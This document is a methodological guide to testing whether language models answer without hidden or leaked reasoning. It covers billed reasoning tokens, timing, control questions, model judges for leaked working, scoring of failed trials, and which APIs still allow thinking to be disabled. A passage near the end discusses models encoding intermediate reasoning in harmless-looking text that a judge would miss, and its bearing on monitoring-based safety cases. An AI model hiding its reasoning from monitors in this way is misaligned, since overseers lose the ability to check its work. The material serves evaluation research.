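A tester can estimate the normal gap between billed and visible output tokens by asking the model to copy answers. If "Reply with 417" is billed as 8 output tokens and the sum 17 × 24 + 9 is also billed as 8, the bill shows no sign of reasoning. If the sum is billed as 20, the model generated extra tokens. The copying requests need the same settings and answer format as the test, because the number of formatting tokens depends on both.

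Providers also differ in what they count as output. OpenAI includes reasoning in the output count, but some records for Google's Gemini models leave it out, so that it appears only in the total. Two user reports show how this can go wrong:

- Google has an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user reports that this interface omitted the reasoning count for a Gemini model, whereas Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, included it for the same model.
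- van der Straeten, in *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, reports that an outdated Google library showed no thinking tokens when he asked the model to transcribe an image. The total was 2,298 tokens higher than the input and output combined. Another call produced no visible output and 6,109 unexplained tokens.

The table sets these records beside the one for o4-mini. All the figures come from users' posts.

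| Model and route | Input | Output | Reported reasoning | Total | Total minus input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI | 17 | 214 | 192 | 231 | 0 |
| Gemini, Vertex AI | 14 | 21 | 78 | 113 | 78 |
| Gemini, OpenAI-compatible interface | 15 | 18 | not shown | 175 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview, outdated library | 1,107 | 1,193 | not shown | 4,598 | 2,298 |

Vertex AI's token counts add up exactly when reasoning tokens are included, so the unexplained tokens in the other two Gemini records are very likely reasoning too, though neither post includes confirmation from Google. Van der Straeten also reports that setting the thinking budget to zero had no effect. A tester using that library would have seen a budget of zero and no reported thinking, and could easily have accepted the run as valid.

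Subtracting the input and output token counts from the total doesn't show whether o4-mini reasoned in this record, because OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as output. To find out which count includes reasoning, the tester can send a hard question with thinking on and see which count grows.

Gateways, which pass requests on to several providers, can also lose the reasoning count. The gateway Routeway says that its output count includes reasoning but that only some responses come with a breakdown. A tester who has to use a gateway should send a sample of the questions directly to the provider and compare the records.

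### Response time

Response time can reveal long hidden reasoning because every hidden token takes time to generate. At 100 tokens a second, 300 hidden tokens would delay the answer by three seconds. But ten tokens, roughly what it takes to write "17 × 24 = 408", would delay it by only a tenth of a second. Ordinary variation in network and server load can easily be larger than that, so timing can't rule out a short reasoning step.

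The tester can mix the copying requests at random with the test questions, so that changes in server load affect both equally. If a group of test replies takes several seconds longer than any copied answer, this suggests that the model reasoned on those questions, even if the average reply time has barely changed.

Testers should time the whole reply, because the first visible word can arrive early for reasons unrelated to the amount of thinking. Hiding Claude's thinking text makes the visible answer start sooner than it would if the API first streamed a summary, but the amount of thinking is the same. OpenAI suggests that developers who want a quick first word have the model write a short preamble before it reasons more deeply. On Claude, changing the thinking setting also invalidates the cached prompt (a stored copy that saves the model from reprocessing the same text), so the first request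 after a change may be slow even with no thinking.

### Control questions

A control question is one that the model can solve easily with written reasoning but shouldn't be able to answer immediately. If the model answers some of these correctly in an immediate-answer test, it probably reasoned somewhere. Testers can also use the score to estimate how often that happened.

Let *q* be the share of trials with hidden reasoning, *a*₀ the accuracy without reasoning and *a*₁ the accuracy with it. The observed accuracy is then

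observed = (1 − *q*) × *a*₀ + *q* × *a*₁.

If a model scores 40 per cent without reasoning and 95 per cent with it, hidden reasoning in 10 per cent of trials raises the observed score by 5.5 percentage points, to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 95 = 45.5 per cent.

The tester can estimate *q* from control questions. Suppose the model solves none of them without reasoning and 90 per cent with it. The first term of the formula is then zero, so the control score is 0.9 × *q*, and a score of 4.5 per cent gives *q* = 5 per cent. The estimate is rough if there are few questions. With 200 controls, 4.5 per cent is nine correct answers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for *q* runs from about 2 to 9 per cent.

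A control score of zero still leaves some uncertainty. If the true control score were *p*, the chance of 300 wrong answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the upper 95 per cent limit on the control score is about 1 per cent. Dividing by 0.9 gives an upper limit of about 1.1 per cent for *q*, and hidden reasoning at that rate would add only about 0.6 points in the 40 and 95 per cent example. With 30 controls, the upper limit on *q* would be nearly 11 per cent, enough to add almost 6 points. The calculation assumes independent trials, so the tester needs 300 different questions and can't ask 30 questions ten times each.

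Good controls require many steps that depend on one another and have too many possible answers for guessing to work, so four-option questions would be a poor choice. For example, a program could generate chains of forty additions and multiplications with random numbers and ask for the last three digits of the result. If every multiplier ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, all thousand endings remain possible, and a random guess is right one time in a thousand. New random numbers also rule out memorised answers.

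The test assumes that the model can't solve the controls immediately. Confirming this on a commercial model would require ruling out hidden reasoning, which is what the tester is trying to do in the first place. If the model can solve a few controls immediately, the formula attributes those answers to hidden reasoning and overestimates *q*, which makes the test look worse than it is. A score of zero on the controls suggests that both immediate solutions and hidden reasoning are rare.

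A more serious problem is that the method assumes *q* is the same for the controls and the test questions. Take the observed score of 45.5 per cent again. If the controls give *q* = 5 per cent, solving the formula for *a*₀ gives

(45.5 − 0.05 × 95) / 0.95 = 42.9 per cent.

If the model actually reasoned on 10 per cent of the test questions, the true figure is 40 per cent, and the correction removes only about half of the error.

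Models seem more likely to think about hard questions. Claude's adaptive mode takes a request's complexity into account, and Zhang and colleagues found that thinking resumed far more often on competition problems than on easier ones. The harder control questions would then overestimate *q* for the test questions, which is the safer error. They could also underestimate it, if a model guesses on a forty-step chain but uses a few hidden tokens on 17 × 24 + 9. Mixing the controls in with the test questions and giving them the same wording and answer format makes a large difference in *q* between the two sets less likely, but can't rule it out.

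The formula is also accurate only if the trials with hidden reasoning are typical of the test. If the model reasons mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, each of those trials adds more to the score. In the extreme case, where the model would have missed all of them without reasoning but gets 90 per cent right with it, a *q* of 10 per cent adds 9 points instead of 5.5.

The controls can miss short reasoning. The 90 per cent figure comes from runs with no limit on reasoning length. A model that gets only ten hidden tokens will fail a forty-step chain, but they may be enough for 17 × 24 + 9. Testers should therefore include controls of several lengths, starting just beyond what the model seems able to do silently. A few correct answers on these shorter chains are harder to interpret, because silent ability could also explain them.

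### What an outsider cannot verify

Outsiders can't check the reported number of hidden tokens by recounting them, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI returns the raw reasoning text. Anthropic computes its thinking token count from that text. The signature attached to each of its thinking blocks contains an encrypted copy, but customers can't read it.

Providers charge for reasoning tokens, so they have little financial reason to under-report them. Honest errors are more likely, such as the apparent mislabelling in Chat Completions. A single token count may also cover work that the customer can't see in detail. OpenAI's "pro" mode, for example, does more model work for each answer and bills for the total tokens. The mode is set separately from effort, so a tester who turns effort down should also confirm that the mode is "standard".

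A tester who runs an open-weight model can print every token and doesn't need the provider's count. For a commercial model, a control score near zero limits how much long reasoning the count could have missed, but the tester still has to trust the provider's count to rule out a step as short as "17 × 24 = 408".

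## Detecting reasoning in the visible reply

Leaked reasoning is easier to catch than hidden reasoning because the tester can read it. But with thousands of replies, a program or another model has to check most of them, and the obvious shortcuts work badly.

### Why length, tags and settings mislead

A reply as short as "408 + 9 = 417" can contain reasoning, and a long one may contain none that bears on the question. Lei and colleagues print two replies by Gemini-3-Flash with nearly the same amount of text before the answer. In one, the model writes 144 words working out US military spending as a share of GDP and ruling out the wrong options. In the other, asked whether Eve was involved in an incestuous relationship, it writes 137 words about the moral value of preserving humanity without mentioning Eve.

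A stray thinking tag is a good reason to inspect a reply, but a missing one is no evidence of an immediate answer.

Testers also cannot rely on turning thinking off, because most models still show their working on open-ended questions. Lan and colleagues write that their forced prompts "consistently succeed" in producing direct answers, but for closed models such as the GPT series, the forced prompt is only a strict instruction, so testers still need to check the replies.

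Searching for phrases that sound like thinking has similar problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how models with a thinking switch write their replies, uses a judge to look for self-corrections and phrases such as "let me check". This suits the study's purpose, since users find such phrases annoying. In an immediate-answer test, the same rules would flag "Let me think: 417" and could easily miss the working in "408 + 9 = 417", which has no narration.

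### Three measures of the visible text

Lei and colleagues split each reply into the final answer and the text before it, here called *T*. They then measure three things.

The Empty-Thinking Rate (ETR) is the share of replies that contain only the answer:

ETR = 100% × (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_N) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of replies, and *e* is 1 if a reply has a readable answer and no other substantive text before or after it, and 0 otherwise.

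Question–Pre-answer Relevance measures how closely *T* relates to the question *Q*. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, converts both into vectors φ(*Q*) and φ(*T*). The relevance is the cosine of the angle between them:

relevance = φ(*Q*) · φ(*T*) / (|φ(*Q*)| × |φ(*T*)|), or 0 if *T* is empty.

Replies that contain only the answer score zero, so a benchmark average can be low just because most replies are of this kind. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.166 on MMLU, but about four-fifths of its replies contained only the answer, so the rest must have averaged about 0.8.

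The Explicit Inference Rate (EIR) comes from a model judge, GPT-5.5, which reads the question and *T* and picks one of five labels:

- generic or off-topic: a lead-in, formatting, or text unrelated to the question
- paraphrase-only: a restatement of the question or of facts it supplies
- relevant non-inferential: a relevant fact or an assertion of the answer, with no step of inference
- explicit reasoning: a computation, comparison, elimination, deduction or similar step
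- unclear

EIR = 100% × (number of replies labelled "explicit reasoning") / *N*

One step, even a wrong one, is enough for the "explicit reasoning" label. Replies with an empty *T* don't go to the judge and count as having no explicit inference. The judge is blinded to which model wrote the text, the setting, the final answer and whether that answer was correct.

### Six replies to one sum

The replies below are invented answers to 17 × 24 + 9, with the scored answer in bold. The relevance entries are what one would expect, not computed scores.

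| Reply | Answer only? | Relevance | Likely label | Counts towards EIR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **417** | yes | 0 | none, *T* is empty | no |
| 408 + 9 = **417** | no | high | explicit reasoning | yes |
| Thanks for asking. Here is the result you wanted: **417** | no | low | generic | no |
| You want 17 multiplied by 24, with 9 added: **417** | no | high | paraphrase-only | no |
| The product is 408. **417** | no | high | relevant non-inferential | probably not |
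| **417**, because 17 × 24 is 408 | no | 0 | none, *T* is empty | no |

The reply "The product is 408" is a problem for anyone who uses EIR to check that a model answered immediately. It states a fact without showing any inference, so one judge could reasonably label it non-inferential, while another might call it a computation. Whichever label it gets, the model wrote 408 before giving its answer. For a clean test, the judge should look for intermediate results as well as reasoning steps.

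Both restatements and calculations can score high on relevance, and a low score doesn't reliably identify empty text. In Lei and colleagues' examples, the phrase "The correct answer is:" scored 0.310, while Gemini's 137-word answer to the question about Eve scored 0.276. Relevance is useful for comparing settings across many replies, but no threshold would classify individual replies reliably.

### How well the judges agree with people

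Lei and colleagues checked the measures on 600 replies, 100 from each of six benchmarks. Five annotators labelled the replies without seeing the model, the setting or the final answer. Their labels for whether a reply contained explicit reasoning matched GPT-5.5's in 98.8 per cent of cases on average, and those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in 96.7 per cent.

These figures slightly overstate the judges' performance, because 198 of the 600 replies had no text before the answer and everyone agreed on those by definition. On the other 402, agreement works out at about 98.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 95.1 per cent for Claude, which is still very good. The annotators also agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.948). But the percentages don't separate missed reasoning from false alarms, and a tester mainly needs to know how often the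 judges miss reasoning.

The two judges also differ in strictness. On multiple-choice questions with thinking off, GPT-5.5 found explicit reasoning in 45.57 per cent of replies and Claude in 40.73 per cent. Under the strict instruction, their rates were closer, at 5.39 and 5.11 per cent. A tester who can run both judges could reject any reply that either flags.

For ETR, a manual check of whether *T* was empty matched the automatic result in 565 of the 600 replies, or 94.2 per cent. The other 35 differed because ETR also requires an answer that a program can read in the required format, so they are little evidence of how well the program recognises extra text.

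The relevance scores had an average rank correlation of 0.829 with the annotators' own ratings. The 198 empty replies probably raise this correlation too, since they rank lowest in both.

### Building a detector

A strict format match should come first, because it is easy to run and leaves little room for judgement. The program takes all the text the API returned, including any readable reasoning field, trims the spaces and checks that the entire text matches a pattern. The pattern is one letter from A to D for a four-option question, or an optional minus sign followed by digits for a sum. If the answer belongs in a box, the contents of the box must match too. This catches the arithmetic that Qwen3-235B sometimes wrote inside the box, which Lei and colleagues' measures miss. The tester should decide before the run whether to allow a final full stop or bold type.

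Some replies that fail the match give the answer first and then explain it. The explanation can't have helped the model reach that first answer, so the program can remove the explanation and test only the answer. This is safe only if something marks the answer, such as a box. Without a marker, a program that takes the first number it finds will treat the 408 in "408 + 9 = 417" as the answer and remove the rest as explanation.

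For arithmetic, another simple rule is to flag any number before the answer that doesn't appear in the question. This catches 408, and also 425 if the model computed 17 × 25 and adjusted. It misses numbers written as words, such as "four hundred and eight", and doesn't help with questions about facts, where the intermediate result might be a name.

A model judge then reads the remaining failures. Lei and colleagues' set-up is a good starting point, including the blinding and the demand that the judge quote the exact words that support its label. A program can confirm that the quoted words really occur in the reply. Two changes make the set-up stricter:

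- The judge should also report whether the text states any value or fact that solves part of the question.
- "Unclear" should count as a failure. In EIR it counts as no inference.

A separate rule for spotting restated questions is hardly worth building. Lei and colleagues searched 477,240 replies for near-copies of the question and found 176, and GPT-5.5 labelled only 477 as paraphrase-only.

Finally, a person should check a sample by hand. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) used the same sequence for a related problem, finding where the correct answer first appears in written reasoning. A program searched for single-integer answers, a model judge handled more varied formats, and the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on each of two datasets and agreed with all of them. But 50 checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent (the upper 95 per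 cent limit), so a tester who needs a tighter bound has to check more.

Most of the replies checked by hand should be ones the judge cleared, because any reasoning it missed will be in those. A few dozen replies that passed the format match are also worth reading, in case the pattern accepts more than intended.

### Misses and false alarms

Researchers describing how models behave can accept both misses and false alarms if they are rare and roughly cancel out. In an immediate-answer test, a miss is usually worse because it counts a reasoned answer as immediate and can raise the score, while a false alarm only removes a valid trial.

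How much harm the misses do depends on how common leaked reasoning is. Let *r* be the share of replies with leaked reasoning and *m* the share of those that the detector misses. Ignoring false alarms, the share of accepted replies that contain reasoning is

*r* × *m* / (*r* × *m* + 1 − *r*).

Suppose the judge misses 5 per cent of the replies that contain reasoning. If 10 per cent of all replies contain it, so will about 0.6 per cent of the accepted ones. For open-ended questions under the strict instruction, the overall rate is 62 per cent, which would leave reasoning in 7.5 per cent of accepted replies. Whether a judge is adequate therefore depends on how often replies contain reasoning, and better controls to reduce that rate may help more than a better judge.

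The safest policy is to accept a reply only if nothing but permitted formatting precedes the first answer, and to use the judge's labels to find out why the other replies failed. This policy rejects replies with generic lead-ins as well as those that reason before answering. If many replies have generic lead-ins, changing the prompt or the prefill makes more sense than accepting those replies based on the judge's labels.

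False alarms distort the results somewhat if they are more common for some kinds of question than others. For example, a judge that tends to treat numbers as signs of reasoning will reject more replies in mathematics than in history. Correct rejections can also distort the results. Baherwani and colleagues warn that models reason against instructions more often on harder problems, so discarding those replies leaves an easier set of problems.

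### What visible text cannot show

A lead-in with no content may still help the model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer improved the accuracy of several open-weight models, while the same filler before the question didn't. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler also helps when the model writes it itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the word "pause" before answering, its accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 71.8 to 82.0 per cent. Selecting easier problems probably doesn't explain most of this gain, because accuracy also rose to 80.7 per cent when the researchers supplied the filler. A judge checking the reply for reasoning would find none in this filler, which is another argument for rejecting lead-ins outright.

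A model could also encode its working in text that looks harmless, for example by letting the choice of words in a polite opening stand for digits. Current models seem to be bad at this, which requires computing an intermediate result and hiding it in a sensible sentence at the same time. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested frontier models on five datasets and found that they couldn't sustain both, and that they did better with meaningless filler. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a given message much more easily than to reason in disguise. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another, but it never did so under any reward they used. A short lead-in also leaves little room for a code. The risk is therefore small for now, but training could change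 that, and a judge that looks for readable inference would miss the encoded reasoning.

These checks cannot detect hidden reasoning. A model may reason first and then reply with only "417", so the tester still needs the reasoning-token count for each reply.

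## Scoring the trials and reporting the result

After the checks, a tester has a set of clean answers and usually some failures, which are replies that include reasoning before the answer or give no answer. How the tester counts these failures can change the score by tens of percentage points.

### One test, four scores

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions. The model gives 120 clean answers, of which 66 are right. Another 50 replies contain leaked reasoning, and 48 of those end in the right answer. The remaining 30 replies are empty.

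| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers only | 66 / 120 | 55% |
| All 200 replies, with empty ones wrong | (66 + 48) / 200 | 57% |
| Every failed trial wrong | 66 / 200 | 33% |
| Every failed trial right | (66 + 80) / 200 | 73% |

The tester wants to know how many of the 200 questions the model can answer immediately, and the 80 failed trials don't show this. If the model could have answered a share *u* of those 80 correctly, its full score would be

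(66 + 80 × *u*) / 200 = 33% + 40% × *u*.

Since *u* lies between 0 and 1, the score lies between 33 and 73 per cent. Dropping the failures amounts to assuming that *u* is 55 per cent, the same as for the clean answers. The 57 per cent figure has no such interpretation. It counts 48 answers that the model worked out in writing as correct and 30 that it never gave as wrong, and it is close to 55 only because these two errors happen to nearly cancel.

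The gap between the bounds always equals the share of failed trials, here 40 per cent. Sampling error gives the 55 per cent figure a 95 per cent interval of about 46 to 64. Asking more questions of the same kind narrows that interval but not the gap between the bounds. To get the bounds within 5 points of each other, the tester needs a failure rate of at most 5 per cent.

A stronger control can narrow the bounds. If a prefill produced clean answers to 70 of the 80 failed questions, and 14 of those answers were right, the bounds would be 40 and 45 per cent. The prefill may itself change accuracy, so the tester should also run it on the other 120 questions. Resending the original request until a clean reply arrives is less sound, because the model may answer immediately only on the runs where it happens to find an answer quickly. The tester can, however, resend requests that fail because of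 network errors, since those errors have nothing to do with the question.

Which bound matters more depends on how the result will be used. Counting failures as wrong lowers the estimate of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. That is cautious for a claim that the model has this ability, but lenient for a safety case that relies on monitoring. Someone making such a safety case should start from the 73 per cent and try to bring it down.

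### Why dropping failures biases the score

Models leak more on questions that need written steps, so the clean answers come disproportionately from the other questions. Suppose that half of the 200 questions are easy and half are hard, and that the clean answers divide like this:

| Questions | Asked | Clean answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 60 | 67% |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
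| All | 200 | 120 | 66 | 55% |

Three-quarters of the clean answers are to easy questions, which make up only half of the test. Weighting the two groups equally gives 43 per cent. A tester can make this correction whenever difficulty can be measured independently of the run, for example by the number of operations in a sum. Some bias probably remains, since the hard questions that the model answered immediately may be easier than the other hard questions.

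Dropping failures doesn't always raise the score. When Lei and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with thinking off, it gave far fewer bare answers in science and mathematics than in the humanities or social sciences. If they had kept only the bare answers, the share of science and mathematics questions among the three groups would have fallen from 29 to 14 per cent. Yet even under the strict instruction, the model was about 84 per cent accurate in science and mathematics, compared with about 71 per cent in the humanities. Dropping the failures could therefore have lowered its score, and would certainly have made the test depend more on recall.

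### What happened when researchers dropped failures

Baherwani and colleagues discarded replies that contained reasoning, and their results for two Claude models show how much discarding them can raise a score. The task was nested arithmetic with five to seven operations per problem. Each row is a different test configuration.

| Model | Replies with reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.1% | 67.4% |
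| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2% | 80.8% |

When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to write the filler numbers itself, it reasoned in about 60 per cent of its replies. When they prefilled the start of the answer, the reasoning almost disappeared and the score fell by about 10 points. If the model's ability to answer without reasoning was the same in both cases, it would have solved only 50 to 53 per cent of the discarded problems that way, compared with 67 per cent of the ones they kept. One would expect this gap if the model reasoned mainly on the harder problems.

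The researchers couldn't use a prefill on Opus 4.6 because its API doesn't accept one. They report that filler raised its accuracy from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent, the largest gain of the 13 models they tested, but note that selection effects may have affected the result. The error margins suggest that these effects are severe. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* replies, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). The published margins of 2.4 and 3.1 points therefore correspond to roughly 400 replies without filler and 80 with it, out of 1,000 problems. Because the two scores come from different and much smaller sets of problems, most of the 30-point gain could be due to selection. For the configuration in which 90.4 per cent of replies contained reasoning, the bounds put silent accuracy between 9 and 99 per cent.

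Lei and colleagues instead kept every reply in the total. They report accuracy separately from the share of bare answers and the share with explicit reasoning. This avoids selection and suits a study of how models respond to instructions. But the accuracy figure mixes immediate answers with reasoned ones, as with Qwen3-235B, which largely ignored the strict instruction on open-ended mathematics.

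Their rule for prefilled replies counts an unusable answer as wrong, so it gives a lower bound on accuracy, like the 33 per cent in the example. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lower bound on multiple-choice questions is 43.5 per cent. About 46 per cent of its answer boxes were unusable, so its upper bound is about 90 per cent.

### A time horizon from 43 benchmarks

Accuracy on one set of questions is hard to compare with accuracy on another. Ward and colleagues converted scores into a time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. The project, which involved the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extended earlier research by co-author Ryan Greenblatt.

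The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. They wrote a prompt for each benchmark and restricted the format with structured output to keep the models from reasoning before answering.

They then estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, which had examples of human times in its prompt. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of the human time *t*. One way to write such a curve is

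success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*)),

where *a* sets the position of the curve and *b* its steepness. Success is 50 per cent where the exponent is zero, so the horizon is *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*).

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 167 to 691 days. Over three years, a doubling time of 373 days multiplies the horizon by about 8, while the ends of the interval give factors of about 94 and 3. The researchers calculated the interval by repeating the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and runs, with an allowance for errors in the human times.

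Leaving out any single model, or using only questions with measured human times, did not change the trend much. The second check is reassuring because it removes times estimated by another language model. Within single subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

As a second measure of difficulty, they counted the tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight at each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and horizons doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571). The similar trends from two quite different measures are encouraging, but both measures use the same answers from the 14 models, so an undetected leak would affect both.

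For the token measure, the researchers also had to drop any question that o3-mini failed on all eight attempts. This is safer than dropping a model's own failed trials, because every model loses the same questions and none can improve its score by reasoning when it shouldn't. It removes some of the hardest questions, but the researchers found that the tested models rarely solved these without reasoning.

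Ward and colleagues' summary post describes the controls but gives no leak rates. Readers need those rates to judge the three-minute figure, because structured output doesn't by itself stop hidden reasoning. The benchmarks also include some factual recall, so part of the score reflects memory. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the many reasoning-heavy questions make the result a good, if imperfect, measure of reasoning.

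A horizon also becomes unreliable when a model gets nearly everything right, because the curve has few failures to fit and the 50 per cent point lies beyond the longest questions in the test. The tester should then report that the horizon exceeds the range of the test, or add longer questions.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Undetected reasoning makes a score too high, an unfamiliar format makes it too low, and a small amount of either can noticeably shift a time horizon. The following example uses an observed horizon of three minutes and an invented steepness of *b* = 0.5.

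| Undetected problem in 10% of trials | True success at three minutes | True horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned first and was right 95% of the time | 45% | 2.3 minutes |
| The model gave a malformed answer, which the tester scored as wrong | 56% | 4.1 minutes |

With a flatter curve, both corrections would be larger.

Ward and colleagues' three-minute estimate is a lower bound only if no reasoning leaked into the answers. Otherwise, leakage, which raises the score, may partly cancel the effect of unnatural short answers, which lower it, and the score doesn't show which error is larger. Both errors mostly affect recent models, because GPT-2 and other early models had no training in long reasoning that could leak out or make a short answer seem strange. The errors could therefore distort the doubling time as well as the latest horizon. The true trend is slower than the measured one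 if undetected reasoning has become more common, and faster if short answers have become less natural for newer models.

There is strong evidence that format alone can ruin a score. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B got none of 1,000 four-digit multiplications right when the prompt contained no solved examples, and 90.6 per cent right with ten examples. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to multiply, so it seems much more likely that they taught it how to answer, although the researchers treat the zero score as inability to do the task. When filler in the form of a list of animal names came before each answer, accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent to zero, and the model abandoned the short format for very long replies.

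It is often hard to tell which error has occurred. The 90.6 per cent comes from a copy of Qwen3.5-397B that the researchers ran locally. Through the gateway OpenRouter, the model scored 99.3 per cent on the same multiplication problems. On nested arithmetic, it scored 0.9 per cent locally and 18.9 per cent through OpenRouter. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the difference in multiplication to how each copy was set up. That explanation is reasonable, but it could mean either that the local set-up handled the format badly or that the model still did some reasoning when run through OpenRouter.

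GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 per cent on nested arithmetic, while GPT-5.2 scored 23.2 per cent. The small error margin implies that the researchers discarded few of GPT-5.5's replies, so discarding replies can't explain the jump. The higher score could reflect a real improvement, or the model could have reasoned in a hidden channel even though the researchers had disabled reasoning through OpenRouter. A reasoning-token count for every reply and a set of control questions would remove most of the doubt.

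### What a report should state

There seems to be no agreed standard for reporting these tests. A reader needs at least the following to judge a score or repeat the test.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Model | the exact version and the dates of the run |
| Route | the provider, gateway or local software |
| Settings | the thinking switch or effort level, the temperature, and the number of runs per question |
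| Prompt | the full text, including the system prompt, solved examples, prefill and any filler |
| Token cap | the name of the setting, its value, and how many replies reached it |
| Token counts | the reasoning tokens for each trial, with missing counts marked as missing |
| Leak rate | the share of replies with reasoning before the answer, for each type of question, and the method of detection |
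| Exclusions | the number of dropped trials, the reason for each, and the rule, which the tester should fix before the run |
| Paired run | accuracy on the same questions with reasoning allowed |

Lei and colleagues come close to this for the settings. For each model, they list the thinking control, the temperature (zero wherever the API allowed it) and the token cap. For the three API models on which thinking can be fully disabled, they also report that the cap cut off at most 0.35 per cent of replies in any group with thinking off or under the strict instruction. Readers can therefore rule out truncation as an explanation for low scores on those models.

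Baherwani and colleagues print the system prompt they used to compare models, which ends "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." They sampled at a temperature of 1, so a repeat run would give somewhat different answers. They also published the seed for their random number generator, so others can recreate the multiplication problems. Ward and colleagues share their questions only on request, to keep them out of training data. Either choice is defensible, but readers depend more on the reported leak rates when the questions are private.

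The report should also state what its error margins mean. Baherwani and colleagues describe theirs as 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the margins match a single standard error. For an accuracy of 45.8 per cent on 1,000 problems, the standard error is 1.6 points, which is the margin they give. A 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide. The wider interval makes no difference to their largest effects, but it matters for gains of two or three points.

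The paired run shows how much of the task the model can do at all. A silent score of 40 per cent is far below what the model can do if it scores 95 per cent with reasoning, but close to it if it scores 45. The paired run needs a high token cap, or long reasoning will hit the limit and lower the score. The run can also lower the upper bound on the silent score, because a model is unlikely to solve silently what it can't solve with reasoning. If the model in the 200-question example got 6 of the 80 failed questions wrong when it was free to reason, the tester could count those 6 as wrong in the silent test too, and the upper bound would fall from 73 to 70 per cent.

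## When the API refuses the controls

A tester can turn thinking off, prefill an answer or force a tool call only if the provider's API allows it. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped allowing some or all of these controls on their most capable models, though several cheaper models still accept at least one. Therefore, whether a clean test is still possible depends on the model.

### What each model accepts

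The table follows Anthropic's documentation as it stood on 25 November 2026.

| Claude models | Released | Thinking off | Prefill | Forced tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | yes | yes | yes |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | yes | no | yes |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | no | no | yes |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | April and May 2026 | yes | no | yes |
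| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | June 2026 | no | no | yes |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | yes | no | yes |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | at high effort or below | no | yes |
| Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | no | no | no |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | no | no | no |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | at high effort or below, with its own setting | no | no |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | at high effort or below | no | yes |
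| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | no | no | no |

The Claude 4.5 models accept a prefill or a forced call only while thinking is off, which the test requires anyway. "High effort or below" excludes the top two of Anthropic's five effort levels, and a request that uses either one returns an error.

Sonnet 5.5 rejects the usual "disabled" value, but its "between_tools" setting also turns off hidden reasoning in tests without tools. The name refers to short progress notes that the model writes between tool calls, not to continued thinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, a response without tools contains only text. Anthropic's troubleshooting page gives the error message for "disabled", which recommends the new setting and adds that "The model does not think before responding".

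As of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's guide lists four models that reject the effort level "none": GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't support "minimal" either. GPT-5.5 still accepts "none". The guide lists no such restriction for GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends for the lowest cost and latency, but supported levels vary by model, so testers have to try "none" to see whether it works. Lan and colleagues could not prefill the GPT models they tested, and OpenAI doesn't document forced tool calls as a way to skip reasoning, so the four models have no documented control for suppressing it.

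Gemini 3 Flash's lowest thinking setting is "minimal", which doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. Testers can disable thinking in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's qwen4-max, and DeepSeek's API also accepts a prefill.

Checking for hidden reasoning became easier even as the controls for suppressing it were disappearing. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how many reasoning tokens a reply used, but Anthropic began doing so only on 27 May 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Before then, anyone testing a Claude model had to rely on thinking blocks and the size of the bill.

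These entries go out of date quickly. Since October 2026, Anthropic's API has reported whether each model accepts "disabled" or "between_tools", so a program can check this just before a run. For prefills and forced calls, the tester can send one request and see whether it fails.

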